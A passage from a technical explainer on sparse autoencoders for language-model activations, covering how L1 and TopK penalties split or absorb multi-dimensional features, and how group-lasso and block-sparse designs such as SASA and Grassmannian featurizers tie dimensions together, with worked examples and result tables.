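The bound is less relevant to real autoencoders than its exponent suggests. A typical autoencoder for a language model has dozens of active latents, so it can use two of them for the weekdays. The bound covers activations with noise and several features only if the entire code has fewer than *d* active latents. The proof also requires the feature to fill at least a small patch of the sphere in its subspace. A curve that winds through many dimensions does not, and even with one active latent, the number of atoms it needs grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

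Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of a tight budget on synthetic activations, each the sum of four features out of 256. They trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents and counted the atoms that accounted for 90 percent of each feature's reconstruction:

| | d = 1 | d = 4 | d = 8 | d = 12 | d = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms per feature, K = 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| Atoms per feature, K = 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
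| Variance explained, K = 64 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| Variance explained, K = 32 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |

Most features used about two atoms per dimension, perhaps because latents cannot be negative, so each dimension needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions. Only the 16-dimensional features broke into hundreds of pieces, and only when K = 32 allowed an average of eight active latents for each feature present. Those pieces did not reconstruct the features well. So TopK does not always split multi-dimensional features, but it can split them severely if K is too small.

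### Why L1 rewards redundant atoms

An L1 penalty can cause splitting even when there is no limit on the number of active latents. Consider an activation of length 1 that points at 45 degrees to two perpendicular atoms, so its coordinates are (0.707, 0.707). Dalili and Mahdavi use a loss with half the squared error,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

which means that soft-thresholding subtracts the full λ from each latent. With λ = 0.2, the best code is (0.507, 0.507). Half the squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.203, for a loss of 0.243.

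If we add a third atom that points along the diagonal, the best code uses only the new latent, with a value of 0.8, even though the two original atoms could already rebuild every point in the plane. Half the squared error falls to 0.02 and the penalty to 0.16, for a loss of 0.18.

No dictionary of unit-length atoms can achieve a lower loss for this activation, and only an atom in exactly its direction achieves 0.18. An activation at 22.5 degrees therefore benefits from the diagonal atom but would benefit more from an atom of its own:

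| Direction of the activation | Loss with atoms at 0° and 90° | Loss with another atom at 45° | Loss with an atom in its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 22.5° | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.180 |
| 45° | 0.243 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

Each additional atom on a circle brings a smaller improvement, but the improvement never quite reaches zero.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for any feature whose activations lie evenly on a sphere of radius *t* in *d* dimensions, provided *d* is at least 2 and λ is less than t/√d. Starting from *d* perpendicular atoms, adding any other direction within the feature's subspace, except the exact opposite of an existing atom, strictly lowers the average loss. This follows from the shrinkage described earlier. Where all *d* latents are active, L1 has reduced each by λ, which leaves an error of λ along every atom. If the new atom has coordinates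 $c$, its dot product with this error can be as large as λ‖c‖₁. Using the new latent lowers the loss if the dot product exceeds λ, which is possible because ‖c‖₁ exceeds 1 for any unit vector that does not lie along a single axis. In the example, the dot product is 0.2 × 1.414, or about 0.28.

They also considered an autoencoder that cannot add atoms but has some duplicates of the original ones. Turning a duplicate even slightly towards a new direction lowers the average loss, so gradient descent can move from the duplicates to a split code.

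The theorem assumes the best possible code for each activation, whereas a real encoder only approximates it. The theorem also considers one feature in isolation. In a real autoencoder, an extra atom for the weekdays leaves one fewer for everything else, so a small improvement on the weekdays may prevent a larger one on another feature. The theorem also does not cover TopK, which causes no shrinkage. If TopK already reconstructs a circle exactly with two latents, a diagonal atom helps only if the latent it saves is useful for another feature.

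Other separable penalties can create a similar incentive. For an activation of length 1, we can compare exact codes that use two perpendicular latents or one latent along the diagonal:

| Penalty | Two latents, (0.707, 0.707) | One latent, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots | 1.68 | 1 |
| L1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 |

L0 and square-root penalties favour the single latent even more than L1 does. The L2 norm is neutral because it depends only on a vector's length, which rotation does not change. Dalili and Mahdavi's autoencoder, SASA, avoids penalising the dimensions separately by switching whole groups of latents on or off.

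Their analysis of how Mistral represents months suggests that splitting is common in practice. They used the autoencoder that Engels and colleagues had trained with a square-root penalty, and counted a latent as specific to months if it fired on at least 20 percent of the occurrences of some month's name but on fewer than 1 percent of background tokens. They found 77 such latents for a feature with 12 main values. The 12 latents that contributed most to the circular representation of the months accounted for only 28 percent of the group's total activity. Some of the others may distinguish between uses of the names, such as dates and historical events, so the count of 77 may overstate the redundancy.

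A broader comparison gave milder results. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped the atoms of published autoencoders by direction and compared the number of atoms in each cluster with the number of dimensions needed to explain 80 percent of their variance. The median ratio of atoms to dimensions was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. The 80 percent cut-off may account for part of this modest excess, since explaining the rest of the variance would take more dimensions.

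### Capture or tiling?

Engels and colleagues trained small L1 autoencoders on points from a circle in the plane and found two different ways of representing it. With two latents, the autoencoder used both on every input, with an offset to keep the circle centred. With ten latents, the latents' directions spread out around the circle, and only some latents were active for each point. The second autoencoder had no natural choice of directions, because rotating them all by the same angle would work equally well.

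Bhalla and colleagues call the first solution capture. An autoencoder captures a manifold if one small, fixed set of latents can rebuild every point on it. The set should have no more latents than the subspace containing the manifold has dimensions. As the input moves around the circle, the values of these latents change, but the set stays the same.

In tiling, by contrast, each latent responds to a limited region of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering when different regions activate almost entirely different latents, and dilution when the sets of active latents overlap a great deal but no compact set can rebuild the whole manifold. A shattered circle of weekdays might have one latent for each day, while a diluted one might have dozens of latents that each respond to several days with different strengths.

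They prove that capture is possible under fairly strict conditions. For a manifold in a *k*-dimensional subspace, some set of *k* atoms must span exactly that subspace, the overall reconstruction must be accurate, and the absolute dot product between any two atoms in the dictionary must be less than 1/(2*k* − 1). For a circle, *k* = 2, so the limit is 1/3 and every pair of atoms must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. A dictionary that tiles the circle with closely spaced atoms violates this condition. The proof is also for an ideal method of finding sparse codes, which a trained encoder may not match.

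Bhalla and colleagues then examined which solution training finds. They built synthetic activations from 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and different values of K. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best at a K of about 4. With a lower K, the manifolds shattered. With a higher K, more latents fired than necessary and each became less specific. Allowing more active latents therefore avoids the problem described by the covering bound but can dilute the code.

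They trained autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B with L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and the Matryoshka design, which requires the first latents to give a usable reconstruction on their own. K or average L0 was 64, 128 or 256, and they analysed only autoencoders that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each known manifold, they selected latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance.

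Averaged over manifolds and autoencoder designs, accuracy kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions in the manifold. If the autoencoders had captured the manifolds, accuracy would have levelled off at that point. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current autoencoders are in the diluted regime. Individual latents also behaved like detectors for parts of a manifold. On the manifold of calendar years, for example, most autoencoders had some latents that fired for years with the same final digit and others that fired for particular decades.

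This result suggests that L1 shrinkage cannot be the only cause of splitting, since some of the autoencoders did not use L1. However, the average could hide differences between the autoencoders, and the experiment does not identify what caused the dilution in each. The experiment also covered only manifolds that the researchers knew how to look for, so it gives little evidence about how often features in general are tiled.

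Tiling makes the shape of the manifold harder to find and use, although reconstruction need not suffer, since the latents can together preserve that shape. Someone who inspects one latent sees only a fragment of the feature, and increasing that latent's value may push the activation off the manifold instead of along it. Different training runs can also divide the same circle at different angles, which may explain some of the disagreement between autoencoders trained from different random weights.

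Latents that belong to a tiled manifold are also difficult to identify by checking which ones fire together, because latents for neighbouring regions rarely fire together if the manifold has shattered. When Bhalla and colleagues regrouped latents after training, they therefore searched for pairs that fired together either unusually rarely or unusually often.

### How a general latent acquires exceptions

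Absorption can occur even when a feature is one-dimensional. *A is for Absorption* describes a latent that appeared to detect tokens starting with S but did not fire on "short". The autoencoder had a more specific latent for "short", and its atom included the direction for "starts with S".

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $f_1$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ is the direction for whatever else is distinctive about "short". Most tokens that start with S produce the activation $f_1$, while "short" produces $f_1 + f_2$. Coding "short" with the merged atom $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ instead of two separate atoms lowers the penalty by as much as merging did in the earlier example. L1 falls from 2 to about 1.41, and L0 falls from 2 to 1.

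The general latent must still fire on other tokens that start with S, which is easy to achieve with a ReLU encoder. If the general latent's encoder direction is $f_1 - f_2$, its value is 1 for $f_1$ and 0 for $f_1 + f_2$, so it now detects tokens that start with S, except "short".

Absorption can also happen gradually. Let δ be the share of $f_1$ that the specific atom has taken over, so that this atom points along $f_2 + \delta f_1$ and the general latent has a value of 1 − δ on "short". The reconstruction is exact for every δ from 0 to 1, but the penalty is not constant:

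| Share absorbed, δ | General latent on "short" | Specific latent on "short" | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

L1 is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which decreases steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1, so an L1 penalty pushes training towards full absorption throughout. L0 is also lower at full absorption, but it drops only when the general latent switches off completely. This fits the earlier finding that absorption persisted under BatchTopK, where switching off one latent makes room for another.

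Absorption requires no extra atoms, unlike the earlier merging of colours and shapes, where ten colours and ten shapes take 100 atoms instead of 20. The autoencoder for "short" needs two atoms with or without absorption, because "short" always starts with S and so needs no separate latent for $f_2$ alone. Absorption can therefore be worthwhile even when the autoencoder has no latents to spare.

Splitting is easier for a researcher to notice than absorption. A split feature has many latents with similar atoms, which suggests that they belong together. An absorbed feature may have a general latent that looks correct on nearly every example, with a few unexplained exceptions. Anyone who uses that latent to detect the feature will miss those exceptions, even though the autoencoder reconstructs the activation accurately.

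In trained autoencoders, the relation between sparsity and absorption is less simple than the calculation suggests. Dalili and Mahdavi measured how often all the main latents for a token's first letter were silent while another latent supplied a substantial part of the letter's direction. In GPT-2 autoencoders with 24,576 latents, the rates were:

| Design | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
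| TopK | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% |
| BatchTopK | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% |

When more latents could be active, the absorption rate fell only slightly for TopK and nearly doubled for BatchTopK. This suggests that pressure for sparsity is not the only cause of absorption. Relaxing the limit on active latents is therefore not a reliable way to prevent it.

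## How does a group penalty tie dimensions together?

A group penalty divides the latents into groups and depends only on the L2 norm of each group. A latent therefore adds little to the penalty if another latent in its group is already large. If two latents in one group represent the circle of weekdays, the penalty is the same at every point on the circle, so adding latents for directions between those two does not reduce it.

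### The group lasso norm

Let $z_g$ be the part of the code that belongs to group *g*. The group lasso norm adds up the L2 norms of the groups:

$$\|z\|_{2,1} = \sum_{g} \|z_g\|_2 = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} z_i^2}$$

Bach and colleagues describe the group penalty as an L1 norm on the list of group norms. It favours codes in which whole groups are zero, but does not favour zeros inside an active group. It reduces to L1 if every group has one latent and to L2 if one group contains all the latents.

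The counting version, $\|z\|_{2,0}$, is the number of groups with at least one nonzero latent. It relates to the group lasso norm as L0 relates to L1, so only the group lasso norm is convex for a fixed decoder.

The name comes from the lasso, a regression method that uses an L1 penalty. In *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, Yuan and Lin (2006) developed a group version that Bakin had proposed in 1999. They wanted to select whole factors, such as a person's region, which enters a regression as several yes-or-no variables. The lasso selects these variables individually, and Yuan and Lin found that it often selected more factors than necessary.

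### How one latent's penalty depends on another

For an active group, the slope of the norm with respect to one latent is

$$\frac{\partial \|z_g\|_2}{\partial z_i} = \frac{z_i}{\|z_g\|_2}$$

Under L1, the penalty's slope is 1 for every positive latent. Under the group norm, the slope for a latent with a value of 0.1 is 1 if the rest of its group is zero, but only about 0.1 if another member has a value of 1. How strongly the penalty pushes a latent toward zero depends on the other members of its group.

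We can also compare the cost of activating a second latent. If one member has the value *a*, giving another the value *b* raises L1 by *b* but raises the group norm by only √(a² + b²) − a:

| Value *b* of the second latent | Increase in L1 | Increase in group norm, a = 0 | Increase in group norm, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.414 |

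If a group is already active, small values in it barely increase the penalty, so the members of an active group are rarely exactly zero.

This dependence is enough to separate the earlier codes A and B, which had the same average L0, L1 and L2. Codes A were (1,1,0,0) twice and (0,0,1,1) twice, while codes B paired each of latents 1 and 2 with each of latents 3 and 4. Codes C were (1,1,1,1) twice and (0,0,0,0) twice. The totals over four codes are:

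| Groups | Penalty | Codes A | Codes B | Codes C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | Group lasso norm | 5.66 | 8 | 5.66 |
| {1,2} and {3,4} | Active groups | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | Group lasso norm | 8 | 6.83 | 5.66 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | Active groups | 8 | 6 | 4 |

With the first partition, each code in A has one active group with norm √2, and each code in B has two active groups, each with norm 1. The penalty now favours A. With the second partition it favours B, so the result depends on which latents the researcher groups together.

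Each penalty has the same total for A and C under the first partition. Both are sums over groups, so we could shuffle each group's values across the four activations without changing the total. A group penalty relates the latents inside a group but does not depend on which groups fire together.

### Why an extra atom gains nothing

In the earlier splitting example, with an activation of length 1 and λ = 0.2, adding a diagonal atom to two perpendicular ones lowered the best L1 loss at 45 degrees from 0.243 to 0.18.

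Now put the two original atoms in one group and replace L1 with the group norm. The best code points in the same direction as the activation and has length 0.8. Half the squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.16, for a loss of 0.18. Nothing in this calculation depends on the angle:

| Direction of the activation | L1, atoms at 0° and 90° | Group norm, same atoms | Either penalty, an atom in the activation's direction |
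|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 22.5° | 0.221 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 45° | 0.243 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

No mixture of old and new atoms can do better if each atom has length 1 and atoms in the same group are perpendicular. Each group's contribution to the reconstruction then has the same length as its part of the code. By the triangle inequality, the length of the whole reconstruction is at most the sum of these lengths, which is the group norm. A reconstruction of length *r* therefore has a penalty of at least λ*r* for any such dictionary, and the lowest possible loss is 0.18.

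A diagonal atom in a group of its own also gives a loss of 0.18, so under the group norm an autoencoder that has already split the feature has the same loss as one that has not.

Requiring the atoms in a group to be perpendicular also matters. If the diagonal atom joined the group of the original two, the code (0.35, 0.35, 0.5), whose norm is only 0.71, would rebuild the activation, and the best loss would fall to 0.13. Adding redundant atoms to a group lowers the penalty in much the same way as making its atoms longer.

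### Thresholding a whole block

Yuan and Lin's groups do not overlap, so they are blocks. To see what the norm does to one block, let $u$ be its values before the penalty, and find the $w$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|u - w\|_2^2 + \theta\|w\|_2$$

1. The penalty depends only on the length of $w$. For any given length, the error is smallest when $w$ points in the same direction as $u$.
2. We therefore need to choose only the length *r*, which minimises ½(‖u‖₂ − r)² + θr.
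3. This is the scalar problem that led to soft-thresholding, so r = max(‖u‖₂ − θ, 0).

The result is the block soft-threshold:

$$w = \max\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\|u\|_2},\ 0\right)u$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a block with values (0.6, 0.8) has norm 1, so its values are halved. A block with values (0.1, 0.2) has norm 0.22, which is below the threshold, so both values become zero.

| Block | Block soft-threshold | Separate soft-thresholds |
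|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.3) |
| (0.1, 0.2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both rules remove the weak block and shrink the strong one, but only the block rule preserves the strong block's direction. L1, which thresholds each latent separately, rotates it from 53 to 72 degrees, towards the axis of the larger latent. If the direction encodes a day of the week, L1 has changed the day as well as the strength of the feature. L1 would also remove a block such as (0.4, 0.4), which the block rule would keep because its norm of 0.57 is above the threshold, even though neither value is.

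The group lasso still has the same shrinkage problem as L1, because the block rule subtracts 0.5 from the length of every surviving block. The counting version, with a penalty of 0.125 per active block, avoids this problem by leaving (0.6, 0.8) unchanged while setting (0.1, 0.2) to zero.

These formulas give the exact answer when all the atoms are perpendicular. If atoms in different blocks overlap, Yuan and Lin's algorithm takes one block at a time, subtracts the other blocks' contributions, applies the formula, and repeats until the values stop changing. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, point out that this algorithm fails if the atoms within a block are not perpendicular. Replacing them with perpendicular ones beforehand changes the penalty, so it generally solves a different problem.

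### The subspace is the unit

Rotating the axes of a block generally changes its L1 norm but not its L2 norm. So if we rotate the block's values and its atoms together, the reconstruction, the group norm and the number of active blocks all stay the same.

Statisticians can represent the same factor with many different sets of perpendicular variables. The lasso may select different factors depending on which set they choose, but the group lasso gives the same answer for all of them. Yuan and Lin gave this as one reason to use the group lasso.

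Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to features that occupy several dimensions in *Structuring Sparsity*. A circle or surface in activation space has no natural axes, so they argue that a penalty should not depend on the axes used to describe it. Rotation preserves a vector's length and can turn it into any other vector of that length. A penalty on one block is therefore unaffected by rotation only if it depends solely on the block's L2 norm.

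The penalty selects whole subspaces, each spanned by the atoms of one block. The block's norm indicates how strongly the feature is present, and the direction within the block indicates the feature's value. A single latent in the block may not mean anything on its own, because another training run could find the same subspace with different axes.

This holds fully only if the latents can take negative values. With a ReLU on each latent, a block with two perpendicular atoms covers only a quarter of the plane, and rotating the atoms changes which quarter it covers. Fel and colleagues omit the ReLU for this reason.

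### A prior that switches blocks on and off

Fel and colleagues also derive the count of active blocks from a model of how activations arise. They suppose that an activation is a sum of contributions from a few blocks, plus random noise:

$$x = \sum_{g} D_g z_g + \varepsilon$$

Here the columns of $D_g$ are the atoms of block *g*, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction. Each block is on with probability *p*, and its *b* values are then drawn uniformly from a ball of radius *R*. Otherwise the block is off and its values are all zero. This is called a spike-and-slab prior, with the spike at zero and the slab spread over the ball.

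The aim is to find the most probable code for a given activation. This is the code with the lowest negative log probability, which has two parts:

- The Gaussian noise contributes the squared reconstruction error divided by 2σ², plus a constant.
- An inactive block contributes −ln(1 − p). An active block contributes −ln p + ln V, where *V* is the volume of the ball, because the density inside the ball is *p*/*V*.

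Switching a block on therefore adds ln((1 − p)V/p), whatever its values are. After multiplying everything by σ², the objective is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_{2,0}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\,V\right)$$

where the values of each block must stay inside the ball. Changing the slab changes the penalty. A Gaussian slab adds a squared L2 term for active blocks, for example, and a density that falls exponentially with the block's norm leads to the group lasso.

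The proof assumes that the decoder is known, whereas an autoencoder has to learn it. It also assumes that every feature occupies a linear subspace of the same dimension and that blocks switch on independently. Absorption involves features that are not independent, such as "short" and "starts with S". Weekday features that lie on a circle do not fill a disc evenly either. Fel and colleagues present the model as a hypothesis about activations, and the derivation does not test it. When each block has one latent, the same steps produce L0, so the choice between L0 and a count of blocks depends on whether features have several dimensions.

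They also conclude that λ rises with the size of the block, since the volume of the ball is proportional to *R* to the power *b*. A larger block would then have to improve the reconstruction more to be worth using. Whether this holds depends on the radius. For *p* = 0.01, λ/σ² is:

| Radius *R* | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 12.9 | 40.0 |

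The derivation compares the probability of an exact zero with a probability density, so measuring activations in different units changes *R* and therefore these numbers. For this reason, the derivation supports the form of the penalty better than any particular value of λ.

Minimising the number of nonzero blocks exactly is NP-hard, as is finding the sparsest code. Alternatives are to minimise the convex group lasso norm instead, add blocks one at a time, or keep only a fixed number of blocks, those with the largest norms, as some trained block-sparse autoencoders do.

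### Unequal groups and sparsity inside a group

When groups differ in size, Yuan and Lin multiply each group's norm by the square root of its number of members. Without this weight, large groups are more likely to be kept because noise adds up over their members. If noise gives every latent a typical size of 0.1, the typical norm of a group is 0.1 for one latent and 0.4 for 16. A common threshold of 0.3 would remove the single latent and keep the group of 16. The weight makes the threshold grow in proportion to the noise, to 1.2 for the group of 16, so both groups are removed.

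In an autoencoder, these weights can restore the incentive to split. A group of two atoms has weight √2, and an atom in its own group has weight 1. In the 45-degree example, the lowest loss with the pair rises to 0.243, while the lowest loss with the diagonal atom stays at 0.18. If all groups are the same size, the weights only rescale λ and the problem does not arise.

The group lasso also keeps every member of a group that it selects, even if only one is useful. Friedman and colleagues address this with the sparse group lasso, which adds an L1 term:

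$$\lambda_1 \sum_{g}\|z_g\|_2 + \lambda_2\|z\|_1$$

For perpendicular atoms, the solution is a soft-threshold of λ₂ on each latent, followed by a block soft-threshold of λ₁ on the result. With λ₂ = 0.2 and λ₁ = 0.3, the block (0.9, 0.1) first becomes (0.7, 0) and then (0.4, 0). A block soft-threshold of 0.5 alone would give (0.40, 0.04), leaving both latents active.

Friedman and colleagues compared the methods in one simulated regression with 100 variables in ten groups, some with many nonzero weights and some with few or none. They judged the sparse group lasso an effective compromise between selecting groups and selecting individual variables. For multi-dimensional features, though, the L1 term makes the result depend on the choice of axes again. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same block becomes (0.71, −0.57), and both latents stay nonzero.

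### Block-sparse recovery and independent subspaces

Signal processing offers evidence that knowledge of the blocks can help to find the right code. Eldar and Bölcskei (2008), in *Block-Sparsity*, studied exact, noiseless signals with a known dictionary and known blocks of *d* perpendicular atoms. If *s* is the largest dot product between unit vectors from two different blocks' subspaces, their condition for recovering *k* active blocks is equivalent to

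$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s} + 1\right)$$

The standard condition for individual atoms has the same form, with *k* counting active atoms and *s* replaced by the largest dot product between two atoms. If both dot products are 0.1 and each block has two atoms, the block condition guarantees recovery of five active blocks, or ten latents. The standard condition covers only five latents, enough for two complete blocks. The block guarantee applies to minimising the group lasso norm and to a greedy method that adds the best-matching block at each step.

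An even earlier version of this idea, from models of vision, learns the subspaces from data. In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) used what became known as independent subspace analysis. Ordinary independent component analysis looks for individual filters whose outputs are as independent as possible. Independent subspace analysis instead makes the norms of projections onto different subspaces as independent as possible, so the outputs within a subspace can depend on each other.

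The norms behaved like complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge of a given orientation regardless of its exact position. Suppose one filter in a pair responds to a striped pattern with cos φ and the other with sin φ, where φ is the position of the stripes within a cycle. Each output changes as the stripes move, but the norm of the pair is always 1. The norm therefore represents whether the pattern is present, and the two outputs together represent its position.

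### Where the groups come from

A group penalty can't be computed until the dimensions are partitioned into groups. Yuan and Lin could group their variables by meaning, because all the yes-or-no variables for a region belong together. The latents of an autoencoder have no meaning before training, so the researcher can put latents 1 to 4 in the first block, 5 to 8 in the second, and so on. Training then determines what each block represents.

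An arbitrary partition like this is less restrictive than it would be in regression, because training can move a feature's decoder atoms into the same block. In the earlier table, swapping the atoms of latents 2 and 3 would make the second partition suit codes A as well as the first does. The researcher still has to choose the number and size of the blocks. The simplest designs put each latent in exactly one block. Other constraints use overlapping or nested groups to express hierarchy, or make the members of a group compete.

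Training may also put unrelated features in the same block. Suppose two unrelated one-dimensional features often occur in the same inputs, each with a value of 1. When both are present, their group lasso penalty is 2 if they are in separate blocks and 1.41 if they share one, and sharing reduces the number of active blocks from two to one. When only one is present, the penalty is the same either way. The penalty therefore favours grouping features that merely occur together, so an active block with two dimensions is not in itself evidence of a two-dimensional feature.

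## How is a block-sparse autoencoder built, sized and read?

A block-sparse autoencoder has the same linear encoder and decoder as an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but it switches latents on and off in whole blocks. Before training, the researcher divides the latents into *G* blocks of size *b* and usually fixes *k*, the number of blocks that may be active on each input. When *b* = 1, this is a TopK autoencoder whose latents can be negative.

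### One forward pass

Let $W_g$ be the rows of the encoder matrix that belong to block *g*, and let the columns of $D_g$ be the block's atoms. The autoencoder processes an activation $x$ in four steps:

1. It encodes the activation as $u_g = W_g x + c_g$ for every block, where $c_g$ is a learned offset.
2. It computes the norm $\|u_g\|_2$ of each block.
3. It keeps the *k* blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. All *b* values in a kept block stay as they are.
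4. It adds up the contributions of the kept blocks, so $\hat{x} = \sum_g D_g z_g$.

Here is an example with the activation (0.6, −0.8, 0.1, 0.2) and three blocks of two atoms. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each atom.

| Block | Atoms | Values | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.22 |
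| 3 | (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71) | (0.49, −0.42) | 0.65 |

With *k* = 1, the autoencoder keeps block 1 and reconstructs (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.05. With *k* = 2, it keeps blocks 1 and 3, even though blocks 1 and 2 would reconstruct the activation exactly. Block 3 overlaps with block 1, so the reconstruction counts part of the activation twice and the squared error rises to 0.525. A greedy algorithm would subtract block 1's contribution before choosing again, and then choose block 2. The autoencoder chooses all its blocks in a single pass, so training has to find weights that make such mistakes rare.

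### Three block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues use the word featurizer for any method that breaks activations into parts. They built three block-sparse featurizers, which differ in how they produce the code. If $\Pi_k$ stands for keeping the *k* blocks with the largest norms, the vanilla version is

$$z = \Pi_k(Wx + c)$$

The block-sparse autoencoder learns its encoder and decoder separately and trains on reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. The squared lengths of a block's atoms must sum to at most 1, because the scale of the codes could otherwise drift and distort the ranking of the blocks. The encoder starts as a scaled transpose of the decoder, which prevents most blocks from dying.

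The atoms in a vanilla block need not be perpendicular, so the norm of the block's code can differ from the length of its contribution. Suppose two atoms have length 0.7 and are 26 degrees apart. The selection step ranks the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally because both have norm 1.41, but their contributions have lengths 1.36 and 0.31.

The Grassmannian featurizer avoids this discrepancy by requiring the atoms in each block to be perpendicular and of length 1. It also uses the atoms as the encoder:

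$$z = \Pi_k(\gamma D^\top x), \qquad D_g^\top D_g = I$$

The name comes from the mathematical term for the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. All blocks share a learned number γ, which corrects the overall scale of the reconstruction. The norm of a block now equals the length of its contribution. Gradient updates gradually push the atoms away from perpendicular, and Fel and colleagues found that correcting them every 20 training steps was enough. Atoms in different blocks can still overlap, as in blocks 1 and 3 above.

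The group lasso featurizer has a free encoder and decoder like the vanilla one, but replaces the fixed *k* with the block soft-threshold:

$$z_g = S_{\theta_g}(W_g x + c_g)$$

Here $S_{\theta_g}$ is the block soft-threshold, with a learned threshold $\theta_g$ for each block. The loss includes the group lasso norm of the code. The number of active blocks can therefore vary between inputs. Tuning λ gave poor control over this number, so Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only when the number exceeds a target.

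All three featurizers also have an auxiliary loss, which trains the blocks ranked just below the selected ones to reconstruct what the selected blocks missed.

### Why the codes are signed

None of the three featurizers applies a ReLU. In the example, a ReLU would change block 1 from (0.6, −0.8) to (0.6, 0), and the squared error with *k* = 1 would rise from 0.05 to 0.69. The block's norm would fall from 1 to 0.6, so a larger autoencoder might not select it.

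A ReLU without an offset also confines a block of two perpendicular atoms to a quarter of its plane. Three perpendicular atoms can reach only an eighth of the directions in their space, and 16 can reach only 1 in 65,536. A feature such as the circle of weekdays uses every direction in its plane, so it would have to be split across several nonnegative blocks.

With signed codes, two unrelated features that never occur together can have opposite directions in the same block. The block's norm is then large when either feature is present, and only the code's direction distinguishes them. The one-dimensional autoencoder that Fel and colleagues use for comparison has the same problem because its codes are also signed.

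### SASA and its nuclear norm

Dalili and Mahdavi designed SASA, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder, for language models. It selects blocks the same way as the vanilla featurizer. Their main version for GPT-2 has 4,096 blocks of six latents and keeps 20 blocks per token, so 120 latents are active. The version for Mistral 7B has 4,096 blocks of eight latents and keeps ten blocks per token on average.

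SASA adds a penalty on the weights to the average reconstruction error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|x^{(n)} - \hat{x}^{(n)}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_g \|D_g W_g\|_*$$

The matrix $D_g W_g$ maps an activation to the contribution that block *g* makes when it is active. Its singular values measure how much it scales each of a set of perpendicular input directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The nuclear norm, $\|\cdot\|_*$, is the sum of the singular values. Penalizing it shrinks them all and sets some to zero, as an L1 penalty does to latents, so a block can use fewer dimensions than it has latents.

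We can see the effect by considering one block and holding fixed the inputs on which it is active. Take a direction in which the activations vary independently of the others, and let *m* be the average squared size of the activation along it, counting zero whenever the block is inactive. The best singular value *w* minimises $m(1-w)^2 + \lambda w$, which gives

$$w = \max\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{2m},\ 0\right)$$

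With λ = 0.1, a direction with *m* = 0.5 keeps 90 percent of its size, one with *m* = 0.1 keeps half, and one with *m* = 0.04 shrinks to zero. The nuclear norm therefore reintroduces some of the shrinkage that TopK selection avoids. It shrinks rare features more, since a feature present on one input in a hundred has a much smaller *m* than an equally strong one that is always present.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on synthetic activations containing features of one to eight dimensions, using blocks of ten latents. They counted how many singular values were needed to account for 90 percent of the sum of all the squared singular values. The penalty lowered this count from 7.1 to 4.2 for blocks matched to one-dimensional features, but only from 8.1 to 7.9 for those matched to eight-dimensional features. The blocks adapted only partly to the features, since a one-dimensional feature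 still occupied about four dimensions. The penalty also lowered explained variance from 98.3 to 97.2 percent.

SASA's auxiliary loss trains dead latents, defined for GPT-2 as those inactive on every token for 100 training steps. It uses up to 384 of them, chosen by the size of their values before selection, to reconstruct the remaining error. These latents are chosen individually, so the loss can train part of a dead block without the rest.

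### A recovery theorem for a single feature

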